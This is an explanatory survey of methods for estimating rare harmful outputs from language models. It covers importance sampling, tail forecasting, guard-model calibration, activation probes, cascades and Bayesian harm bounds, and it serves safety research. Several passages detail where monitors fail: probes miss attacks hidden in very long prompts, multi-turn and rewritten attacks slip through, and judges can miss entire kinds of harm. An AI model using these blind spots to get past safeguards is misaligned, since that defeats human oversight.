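Splitting was best or nearly tied for best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, and pairing was best when underestimates were penalized more. This is because pairing usually overestimates. On one distribution of Python tokens, its loss for the one-layer model at α = 2 was 5.3, about the loss it would have if every estimate were 550 times too high. Splitting's estimates were closer to the truth on most tokens but sometimes far too low.

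Whether such overestimates are acceptable depends on the use. If the true probability is one in 100 million, an estimate 500 times too high is still only one in 200,000, and a guardrail that blocks actions with an estimated risk above 5% would allow it. If the true probability is one in 1,000, the same error gives an estimate of 50%, and the guardrail would block an action that is almost always safe.

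The very large losses for importance sampling come mostly from its estimates of zero. With the ε used at α = 2, estimating zero when the true probability is one in 100 million gives a loss of about 30,000. A larger ε would make this loss much smaller, so the size of these losses depends partly on the tester's choice of ε, but an estimate of zero is still a failure.

Splitting takes random steps that follow an assumed distribution of activations, and its estimates depend on how quickly the tails of that distribution fall off. Parulekar and Liu tested this on 12 target tokens with the hardest inputs, strings of hexadecimal characters. With a normal distribution, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. That fell to 8% with their usual heavier-tailed distribution and to zero with an even heavier-tailed one. Splitting can also reach activations that no real text would produce,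 and it took 300 to 400 times as long as pairing.

The reference probabilities are uncertain too. For a token with a one-in-a-billion probability, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four hits, so the estimate has a typical error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest hits, splitting no longer consistently beat pairing at α = 1.5. Both studies cover only tiny models and single tokens, so neither shows which method would work best on a full reply from a modern model.

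### Harmful replies that appear only after thousands of samples

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied full replies from larger models, keeping the question fixed and letting the reply vary. The questions were 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without jailbreaks. For each question, they generated one greedy reply and then 10,000 random ones from each of five safety-trained models. A learned judge scored each reply for harmfulness.

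| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy reply | Questions with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts a question if it drew even one harmful reply, so most of the replies may still have been refusals. But a test with one reply per question would have missed nearly all of these cases. It could also rank the models wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, but to more questions after 1,000 samples each.

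To measure these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They sampled replies from an altered version of each model that gives harmful replies more often, then reweighted the replies to match the original model's probabilities. If the two versions differ too much, a few replies with large weights dominate the estimate, so they chose how much to alter the model by testing different settings on a tenth of the questions.

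The method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Plain sampling would have only a 5% chance of finding a harmful reply in 500 samples, and the 3/n rule requires 30,000 clean replies to bound the rate at that level. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in replies to ordinary questions. The reduction in samples was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

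At about 500 replies per question, a developer could check a harm estimator's scores on 1,000 questions by generating and judging about 500,000 replies. That is practical for an occasional audit but not for checking every question as it arrives. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. Each sample from an agent that takes hundreds of steps would require far more computation.

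The comparison with plain sampling supports the method only for probabilities down to about one in 10,000, because the reference estimates used 10,000 samples. Even a reference estimate of one in 1,000 is based on only about ten harmful replies, so the true value could be half the estimate or nearly twice it. Angell and colleagues left out questions where plain sampling produced no harmful replies. Some of their importance sampling estimates are as low as five in a trillion, and nobody has checked these directly.

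Pernice and Aranguri report a larger reduction in rollouts in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). They blend a model with a less safe variant in different proportions, measure the rate of harmful replies where it is high enough to observe, and extend the trend to the original model. They found that the logarithm of the rate falls roughly linearly as the original model's share increases. If the rate is 10% at a share of 0.5, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.7, the estimate for the original model, at a share of 1, is one in a million.

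They tested this on Qwen 3 4B, using requests that had produced no harmful reply in 100 samples. The task was to distinguish requests that got at least one harmful reply among 100,000 from those that got none. Their method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it beat importance sampling. This test measures whether the method ranks requests correctly, not whether its probabilities are accurate. If the line bends before it reaches the original model, the estimate could be off by orders of magnitude, and the fitted points would not show the bend.

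### The same question in different words

Angell and colleagues also asked another language model to rewrite 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. Many of these rewordings changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

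Picking the worst of 25 noisy estimates would exaggerate this effect, so they checked it with plain sampling. For each of 100 questions, they drew 100 replies to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The share of questions with at least one harmful reply rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The probability of a harmful output can differ by a factor of 100,000 between two nearly identical questions, which makes both fast and slow estimates harder to trust. A careful measurement for one wording does not carry over to the next. A network trained to predict these probabilities would face the same problem, because it has to generalize from the wordings in its training data, and networks often give similar answers to similar inputs.

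A probability of harm therefore has to refer to both a model and a stated distribution of questions. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make this explicit in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They generate artificial prompts from random numbers and use a form of splitting to estimate the probability of an extreme response. Their method uses only the model's replies, as few as 200 of them, so they could apply it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights are not public. However, they measured excessively long or repetitive output, which wastes computing time but is much easier to recognize than harm. The probabilities varied substantially between prompt distributions, and the researchers caution against treating them as the rates real users would see.

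### Forecasting the worst of many new questions

After testing a few thousand questions, a developer still has to estimate the risk from millions of new ones. Angell and colleagues start with F(τ), the share of tested questions whose probability of harm is at most τ. If new questions come independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of n exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

If one question in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, for example, the chance that at least one of 5,000 does is 99.3%. They divided their 7,725 reworded questions at random and used 30% to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions agreed well with the actual worst cases, but this is a fairly easy test because rewordings of the same question could appear in both groups.

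The formula gives zero if no tested question exceeds τ, however many new questions arrive. But by the 3/n rule, if none of 1,000 tested questions exceeds τ, up to 0.3% of all questions still might, which would be 270 of the next 90,000.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate beyond the tested questions instead. They call a question's probability of producing the harmful output its *elicitation probability*, and write Q(n) for the level that one question in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions

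−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

when n is large, with constants C and k that depend on the model and the questions. They estimate both constants from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 questions. The one-in-100 level is a probability of one in a million, and the one-in-1,000 level is one in 10,000. The values of −ln Q are then 13.8 and 9.2, so −ln Q falls by a third when n grows tenfold. Two more tenfold increases at the same rate give 6.1 and 4.1. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 questions is therefore e^(−4.1), or about 1.7%, although no tested question had a probability above about one in 10,000.

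Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they generated 100,000 requests and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They then compared the forecast with the actual highest probability. Forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all settings.

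The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, so most of its errors were overestimates.

For comparison, Jones and colleagues also fitted a smooth curve to the elicitation probabilities of all the tested requests, not just the top ten. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time. The difference between the two methods was larger when they were used to forecast how often a request would exceed a high threshold that no tested request had reached. As the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 requests, the top-ten method's average error fell from 0.84 to 0.76 orders of magnitude, while the full curve's rose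 from 3.31 to 4.04. More data on typical requests made the curve's forecasts of rare ones worse, which is direct evidence for the first section's concern about average accuracy, although it comes from a simple curve and not a neural network.

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated only the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, which takes a single pass through the model. That probability can be far lower than the probability of any harmful reply, because a model can express the same instructions in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 requests and checked each reply for the keyword. The forecasts were still fairly accurate. They were right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would produce the keyword in more than half of its replies. But this experiment took at least a million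 replies per substance, a number that the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues could reduce.

The total risk can be high even when each request is unlikely to produce a harmful reply. If 500,000 requests each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 99.3%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they used 1,000 tested requests.

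The researchers assumed in all their forecasts that future requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones. They did not test what happens when the distribution changes, for example when attackers adapt to the model's refusals. The largest deployments they simulated were less than 1,000 times the size of the test sets, while a popular model answers billions of requests a day.

### The judge is a harm estimator too

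For full replies, testers usually rely on a learned judge to decide which ones are harmful. Angell and colleagues used a small language model trained for this purpose on the harmful requests, and a larger general model for flattery and made-up facts. Pernice and Aranguri used GPT-5.4-mini. Such a judge is itself an amortized estimator. Its task is easier than predicting harm from the request alone, because it can read the reply, but the final probability inherits its errors:

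measured rate = true rate × share of harms caught + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate.

Suppose one reply in a million is harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies but wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. The measured rate is then about one in 10,000, which is about 100 times the true rate. Taking more samples does not correct this error, because the estimate converges to the wrong rate.

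False alarms could also inflate the counts of questions with at least one harmful reply. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of questions, even if all 10,000 replies to each question were harmless. Llama-3.1-8B's figure of 74% would then be mostly uninformative. The judge can't have been this unreliable for every model, since Olmo-3-7B's figure was only 17.9%, but the judge's false alarm rate may differ between models that phrase their refusals differently.

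People can correct false alarms by reading the flagged replies. In three million replies, a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 produces about 300 false alarms, and reviewers could read that many replies in a few days. Finding the harmful replies that the judge missed is much harder, because they are among nearly three million unflagged replies.

If the judge misses 10% of harms of every kind, the measured rate is only 10% too low. But if it misses every harm of one kind, such as subtle sabotage in code, the measured rate for that kind is zero under every sampling method. Importance sampling can even make such harms less likely to be sampled, because Angell and colleagues chose their altered models by how well they produced replies that the judge flags. They warn that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that escapes detection. The Alignment Research Center's proposal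 also depends on a detector with a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, and the center acknowledges that it does not know how to build one.

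## Guard models and activation probes that score requests for harm

The judges in the previous section score replies during tests, when a developer can wait for the result. A chatbot in daily use needs an estimate for every request within a fraction of a second, using a small fraction of the compute needed to answer. Developers use two kinds of amortized estimator for this. A *guard model* is a language model that classifies a request, a reply or both as safe or unsafe. An *activation probe* is a much smaller classifier that reads the internal activations of the language model handling the request.

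### From a score to a decision

Developers usually make a guard model by training an existing language model further on labelled conversations. The guard receives an instruction and the text to judge, and its next token is the verdict. To choose that token, it calculates a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the logits z of the two possible verdicts into a probability:

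P(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe)).

If the logits are 4 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the probability is 95%.

A probe takes as input the several thousand numbers that the monitored model calculates for each token at each layer. The simplest kind, a linear probe, scores each token by multiplying these numbers by learned weights and adding the products. It then averages the token scores and converts the average, s, into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

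The probe adds almost no computation because it reads activations that the monitored model calculates anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

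For both guard models and activation probes, the developer sets a threshold, and the system blocks or reviews any request that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

### How well calibrated guard models were in 2024

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. The average expected calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% for guards classifying requests and from 11.4% to 28.0% for those classifying replies. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

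Calibration was generally worse on adversarial prompts, which people or programs had written to get past a model's safeguards, than on the replies to them. WildGuard, the most accurate guard on the prompts, had an F1 score of 92.8% (a measure that combines the share of harms caught with the share of flags that are correct) but a calibration error of 34.9%. An F1 score of 92.8% means that at most 13% of the verdicts were wrong, so most of the calibration error, at least 21 of the 34.9 points, must come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence.

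The guards' reliability also depended on which model had written the reply. Across ten models, the calibration error of Meta's original Llama Guard ranged from 10.5% to 49.4%, and WildGuard's from 9.2% to 37.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on replies from a single model generalize poorly to others. Some of the variation may be noise, because there were fairly few replies from each model and small samples inflate measured calibration error.

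Some guards also judged the request when they should have judged the reply. The researchers replaced replies with a blank space and tested three versions of Llama Guard. The average probability these models gave that the reply was safe was about 63% after safe requests, but only 16–29% after unsafe ones.

Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the probabilities without retraining the guards. In temperature scaling, the developer divides both logits by a number T, chosen on labelled examples. If the logits differ by 5, the guard's confidence is 99.3%, and T = 4 reduces it to 78%. Liu and colleagues chose T on one benchmark and applied it to the rest. For the original Llama Guard, the average error fell from 28.5% to 26.3% on requests and from 22.7% to 19.4% on replies. But for MD-Judge, the best-calibrated guard on replies, the average error on replies rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

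Another method, *contextual calibration*, needs no labelled examples. It runs the guard on a blank input and divides the guard's later probabilities by those it gave the blank. This lowered the error for five of the six guards that classify requests, by 0.2 to 2.9 points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

### Newer guards and better recalibration

Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 12 released guards on seven benchmarks and found average calibration errors between 9.5% and 25.8%. Llama Guard 3 had the lowest error, at 9.5%, while its successor, Llama Guard 4, had 12.7%. The largest version of Qwen3Guard was the best of the 12 at ranking unsafe text above safe text, but its calibration error was 13.8%.

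Guard models also still confuse requests with replies. Lek and colleagues paired each safe reply first with a safe request and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe request, the share of replies classified as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 13 for Llama Guard 4. It rose by only 0.4 points for NemoGuard, which uses separate instructions for judging requests and replies.

They built their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, on a different principle. Instead of predicting a verdict from the text, it estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, and scores the text by

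s = ln p(text | unsafe) − ln p(text | safe).

This makes the guard account for all of the text instead of a few alarming words. Its average calibration error was 8.75%, the lowest of the 13 guards compared. However, on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to kill a mosquito, its error was 15.1%, compared with 7.0% for Llama Guard 4.

Temperature scaling worked much better in *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), where it cut the calibration error of six general-purpose language models acting as moderators by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Hu chose T on half of the test items and measured the error on the other half, so both halves contained the same mix of benchmarks. Liu and colleagues applied T to new benchmarks, which probably explains much of the difference, although the two studies also tested different models. A correction fitted to past requests may therefore help little with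 a new kind of request.

Temperature scaling also does not change the order of the scores, so no value of T can move a harmful request above a harmless one that scored higher. With T = 4, a 1% probability of harm becomes 24%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would now block that request. But the developer could have blocked the same requests by lowering the threshold on the original scores.

A model can be well calibrated on average and still miss many harmful items. Of the five models in Hu's main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error, 12.7%, yet it missed 54% of the harmful items. Its calibration error was 31% on harmful items and 6% on harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B, in contrast, flagged 85% of the harmless items. Dedicated guards gave fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but Llama Guard 3 still missed 34.5% of the harmful items. ShieldGemma missed 50.2%,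 partly because its policy covers only four kinds of harm.

### Probes and harmless requests on dangerous topics

Probes can look nearly perfect on broad test data but fail when the harmful and harmless requests are more alike. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes for five language models on 100 harmful requests and 100 everyday ones. On similar new data, the probes scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 99.6% of the time (this rate is the AUROC; chance is 50%).

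Schwarz then tested the probes on 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair shared a topic and had similar wording, but one asked for harmful help and the other for legitimate work, such as analysing malware instead of deploying it. The AUROC fell to between 70% and 86%. With thresholds that caught about 95% of the harmful requests in the original data, the probes caught 94–100% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also blocked 69–99% of the harmless ones. More flexible probes blocked fewer harmless requests but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones.

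Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs, and these probes could make the distinction in all three models tested. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but a probe could separate the original training data without it.

A threshold chosen on one kind of request can also exaggerate how much a probe adds to a model's own refusals. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), researchers set a probe's threshold on plainly worded harmless prompts, and the probe then flagged 72–79% of the disguised harmful prompts that the model had answered. But disguised harmless prompts can trigger false alarms too. When the researchers allowed the monitors only as many false alarms on those prompts as the model's refusals produced, the monitors worked no better than the refusals.

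### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes on kinds of input missing from their training data. The probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training data was mostly short prompts, with a few multi-turn conversations. The team kept four kinds of input out of training: very long harmless prompts (averaging more than 900,000 tokens), very long prompts containing an attack request, requests disguised with known jailbreaks, and requests that another model had rewritten to avoid detection.

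The table shows error rates for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when the team prompted it to classify the requests itself.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
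| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Rolling-window probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Probe found by automated search | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The first two probes failed on long attacks because they average over all tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average is 2, which indicates harm. In a million-token prompt, it is −0.9994, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. An *attention probe* gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but this may not be enough. If each harmful token counts 400 times as much as any other, the weighted average is about 5 in the short prompt but −0.77 in the long one.

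One remedy is to use the highest-scoring token instead of an average, since harmless text can't dilute a maximum. But a longer prompt gives more chances for a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and a million-token prompt has a 63% chance. One probe that used the maximum missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. As a compromise, the rolling-window probe takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so a single odd token matters less.

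More varied training data also solved the problem. An attention probe trained on long inputs missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, although training cost 22 times as much. The automated search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the probe's code, found a design that did nearly as well after training only on short inputs. However, the search used some long inputs to compare designs, so the long attacks were not an entirely new kind of input.

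Attacks spread over several turns remained difficult to detect, even though the training data included a few (41 of 3,175 prompts). The rolling-window probe missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks in the test and 42% of the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Unfamiliar attacks were not always harder to detect. The rolling-window probe missed 8.6% of short attacks similar to its training data but only 2.4% of known jailbreaks, which were not in that data. Perhaps the jailbreaks' disguises made the requests look suspicious. The results therefore support only the claim that probes fail when a new input changes the quantity they measure, as a million harmless tokens change an average.

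### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

A *cascade* combines an estimator that uses little compute with one that uses more. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe's score. They treat requests that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those above the upper one as harmful, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest.

At the best setting, about 8% of requests went to Gemini (an appendix to the study gives about 3%), and the cascade had a lower weighted average error than either the probe or Gemini alone. The weighting counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as much as a missed attack. A cascade could beat Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain.

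A cascade can make fewer errors than either of its parts if they make different mistakes. Suppose that, on 1,000 requests, the probe makes 25 errors and the larger model makes 20. The probe is uncertain about 80 requests, which include 20 of its errors, and the larger model gets only 8 of those 80 wrong. The cascade then makes 5 + 8 = 13 errors. It avoids the larger model's other 12 errors because the probe is right about those requests.

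Anthropic uses a similar design. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system in which a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a guard model, and the final score is a weighted average of the two models' scores. They ran it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe escalated 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. It used about a fortieth of the compute used by a single guard model that reads every exchange. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to bypass it to get information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious weakness but no method that worked on all eight target questions.

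The probe's scores also matched the guard's less closely than two guards' scores matched each other. This helps explain why averaging the probe's and guard's scores improved detection, much as averaging learned and physical forecasts improved cyclone predictions.

### Confident errors never reach the larger model

A cascade corrects the fast estimator only on inputs where that estimator is uncertain. *CT0* (2026) describes a cascade that sent about 34% of requests to a larger model. The cascade caught 94.4% of harmful requests and raised false alarms on 14.8% of harmless ones, while the larger model alone caught 96.6% and raised false alarms on 14.3%. The cascade used less compute, but it was less accurate because some requests that the fast model had confidently misclassified never reached the larger model.

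Hu measured this limit by assuming that people review the half of the items a model is least confident about. For Qwen2.5-32B, the error rate on the remaining half was 4.4%, compared with 13.6% on all items. For OLMo-2-7B, it was still 24.7%. OLMo's low average calibration error did not help, because a cascade needs wrong answers to have lower confidence than right ones. Temperature scaling can't provide this, since it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

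A cascade can fail completely on long prompts. In the example above, the linear probe's average is −1 for a harmless prompt of a million tokens and −0.9994 for one that contains a hidden attack. To send the attack to the larger model, the cascade would need a range of scores so wide that it would also send nearly every harmless prompt of that length.

The scientific workflow that falls back to slower sampling is partly protected against this because it separately tests whether the data look unfamiliar, whereas these cascades rely on the fast estimator's own score. A developer could also send a random sample of low-scoring requests to the larger model, which would reveal common errors but not rare ones.

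### One harmful request in 100,000

Even an accurate estimator produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and one in 100,000 is harmful. An estimator that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would flag about 95 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones each day.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
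|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,989,900 |

Only about one flagged request in 106 is harmful. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, the day's flags take about 840 hours, or the work of 105 people. The share of flags that are correct, called the *precision*, is

precision = π × R / (π × R + (1 − π) × F),

where π is the share of requests that are harmful, R is the share of harmful requests caught and F is the false-positive rate. On a test set that is half harmful, the same estimator has a precision of 99.9%. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, therefore also calculates precision for assumed harm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

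If one request in 100,000 is harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001% for half of the flags to be correct. Confirming such a rate takes about 300,000 harmless test requests with no false alarms, by the 3/n rule from the previous section. Kramár and colleagues' largest harmless test set had about 33,000 prompts.

The scores also need correcting for the rarity of harm. LLaDA-Guard's formula assumes that safe and unsafe text are equally common, so a score of 99% means the odds of harm are 99 to 1 under that assumption. If only one request in 100,000 is harmful, those odds shrink by a factor of about 100,000, and the probability of harm is about 0.1%. A guard that is well calibrated on a balanced benchmark would therefore greatly overstate the risk of most requests it flags in use.

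Real detectors can do much worse than the estimator in the table. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. When 2% of cases were attacks, it raised 12 false alarms for each attack it caught. At one attack in 100,000, the same error rates would produce about 25,000 false alarms per attack caught. At the 2% rate, the detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them resembled attacks.

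A second stage reduces false alarms, but by less than its average error rate would imply. Suppose a larger model rechecks the 10,095 flagged requests, keeping 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly keeping 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then see about 90 real harms and 100 false alarms. But the harmless requests that reach the second stage are the ones the first stage mistook for harmful. If the larger model wrongly keeps 20% of them, reviewers would see 2,000 false alarms. Anthropic's cascade flagged 50 of every 100,000 requests, so if only one in 100,000 were harmful, at most 2% of the flags would be correct.

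A guardrail that blocks requests automatically doesn't need reviewers, so it can tolerate low precision if a false alarm does little damage. Hu compares moderators by their expected cost,

cost = (1 − π) × F + π × λ × (1 − R),

where λ is the cost of a missed harm relative to a false alarm. With the numbers in the table, blocking is better than letting everything through whenever a missed harm is more than about 105 times as costly as a false alarm. A catastrophe would easily meet this condition.

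However, R is an average over all harmful requests, so an estimator could miss every catastrophic request and barely change R, as with the rare region in the first section.

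## The Bayesian harm bound and what happens when its posterior is approximated

Guard models and probes learn from labelled examples, so they learn little about kinds of harm that rarely appear in their training data. A Bayesian guardrail would instead assess an action using several theories of how the world works. A theory can predict that an action would be catastrophic even if no similar catastrophe has ever happened, much as the equations of physics can predict a storm stronger than any on record.

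In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove that a Bayesian guardrail can bound the true probability of harm even when the correct theory is unknown. The work follows from a concern Bengio raised earlier that year in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, that a superintelligent AI making confidently wrong predictions about harm would be too dangerous to accept. But the proofs assume an exact posterior over theories. In most real settings, a neural network would have to approximate the posterior, and a very small error in it can stop the guardrail from warning of harm.

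### A bound from the most pessimistic plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues introduce the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories. All the theories fit the data equally well and one is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, members with wrong theories can pull the average below the correct member's estimate. If it uses the highest estimate instead, the result can't be lower than the correct member's.

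Real theories are not equally plausible, so the rule has to take their posteriors into account. Each theory τ gives a probability to the observed data D, and Bayes' rule gives its posterior,

P(τ|D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D|τ).

Each theory also gives a probability of harm, P(harm|x, τ, D), where x describes the situation and the proposed action. Harm can be any event that either happens or doesn't. The usual Bayesian prediction averages over the theories:

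P(harm|x, D) = Σ P(τ|D) × P(harm|x, τ, D), summed over all τ.

This is how the reviewer in the first section arrived at 8%. The average is the best single prediction if the prior is right, but it can be far below the harm probability under the true theory, τ*.

Bengio and colleagues prove two main bounds on that probability. Proposition 3.3 picks the theory τ̃ with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. After enough observations,

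P(harm|x, τ*, D) ≤ P(harm|x, τ̃, D).

The proposition requires a finite or countable set of theories that includes the true one, and the true theory's prior must be above zero. No two theories may make identical predictions, and the observations must be independent draws from a single distribution. Under these conditions, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior. From then on, another theory can have a higher product of posterior and harm probability only if its harm probability is higher, so the inequality holds. The proposition does not give the number of observations needed. Independence is unrealistic for an agent, because its actions affect what it observes next.

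Proposition 4.5 does not need independence. It uses a *plausible set* of theories. To build it, rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each theory i for which

P(i|D) ≥ α × (total posterior of theory i and every theory ranked above it).

The parameter α lies between 0 and 1. When α is 1, only the most probable theory stays in the set, and lowering α admits less probable ones. If α is less than δ × P(τ*), where P(τ*) is the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

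P(harm|x, τ*, D) ≤ the highest P(harm|x, i, D) among theories i in the plausible set,

at every time step and for every action.

The proof relies on the fact that data from the true theory τ* tend to support it, in the sense that the expected value of 1/P(τ*|D) never rises as data arrive. The true theory's posterior therefore has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. If it never falls that low, it stays above α, and the true theory stays in the plausible set because the total on the right of the plausibility test can't exceed 1. The highest harm probability in the set is then at least the true one.

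For example, if the true theory has a prior of 1% and the developer wants the bound to hold with 95% probability, α must be below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The developer doesn't know which theory is true, so choosing α means guessing how low its prior might be. If the true theory is not among the candidates, neither proposition applies.

Using the highest estimate also helps against an agent that tampers with the evidence. Under one theory, the harm signal shows when harm happens, and under another, it shows when someone records harm. While the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so data cannot distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, both very probably stay in the plausible set until the recording first fails. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail could therefore block the first attempt to tamper.

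### The exploding bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a small bandit game. In each episode, an agent chooses among ten actions, called arms, at each of up to 25 steps. Each arm has a known list of ten zeros and ones, and a hidden list of the same length determines the rewards. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a one, and each reward also includes random noise with variance 1. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, which counts as a death. The limit is roughly equal to the best arm's average reward, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous.

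Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory. The agent starts by giving every theory equal probability and updates after every reward. It chooses arms at random but favours those with a higher expected reward. Before each choice, a guardrail removes every arm whose estimated probability of explosion is above a threshold, and the episode ends if no arms remain. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

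| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Harm probability under the true theory | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 0.1 |
| Average | Average over the posterior | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Proposition 3.3 | Theory with the highest product | Few deaths but little reward |
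| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Highest in a large plausible set | Few deaths but little reward, because it blocks almost every arm |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Highest in a very small plausible set | Frequent deaths, because it rarely blocks an arm |

The experiment shows that α controls a trade-off between safety and usefulness. With intermediate values of α, the guardrail based on Proposition 4.5 performed about as well as simple averaging, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more, so the experiment does not show that the pessimistic rule is better in practice.

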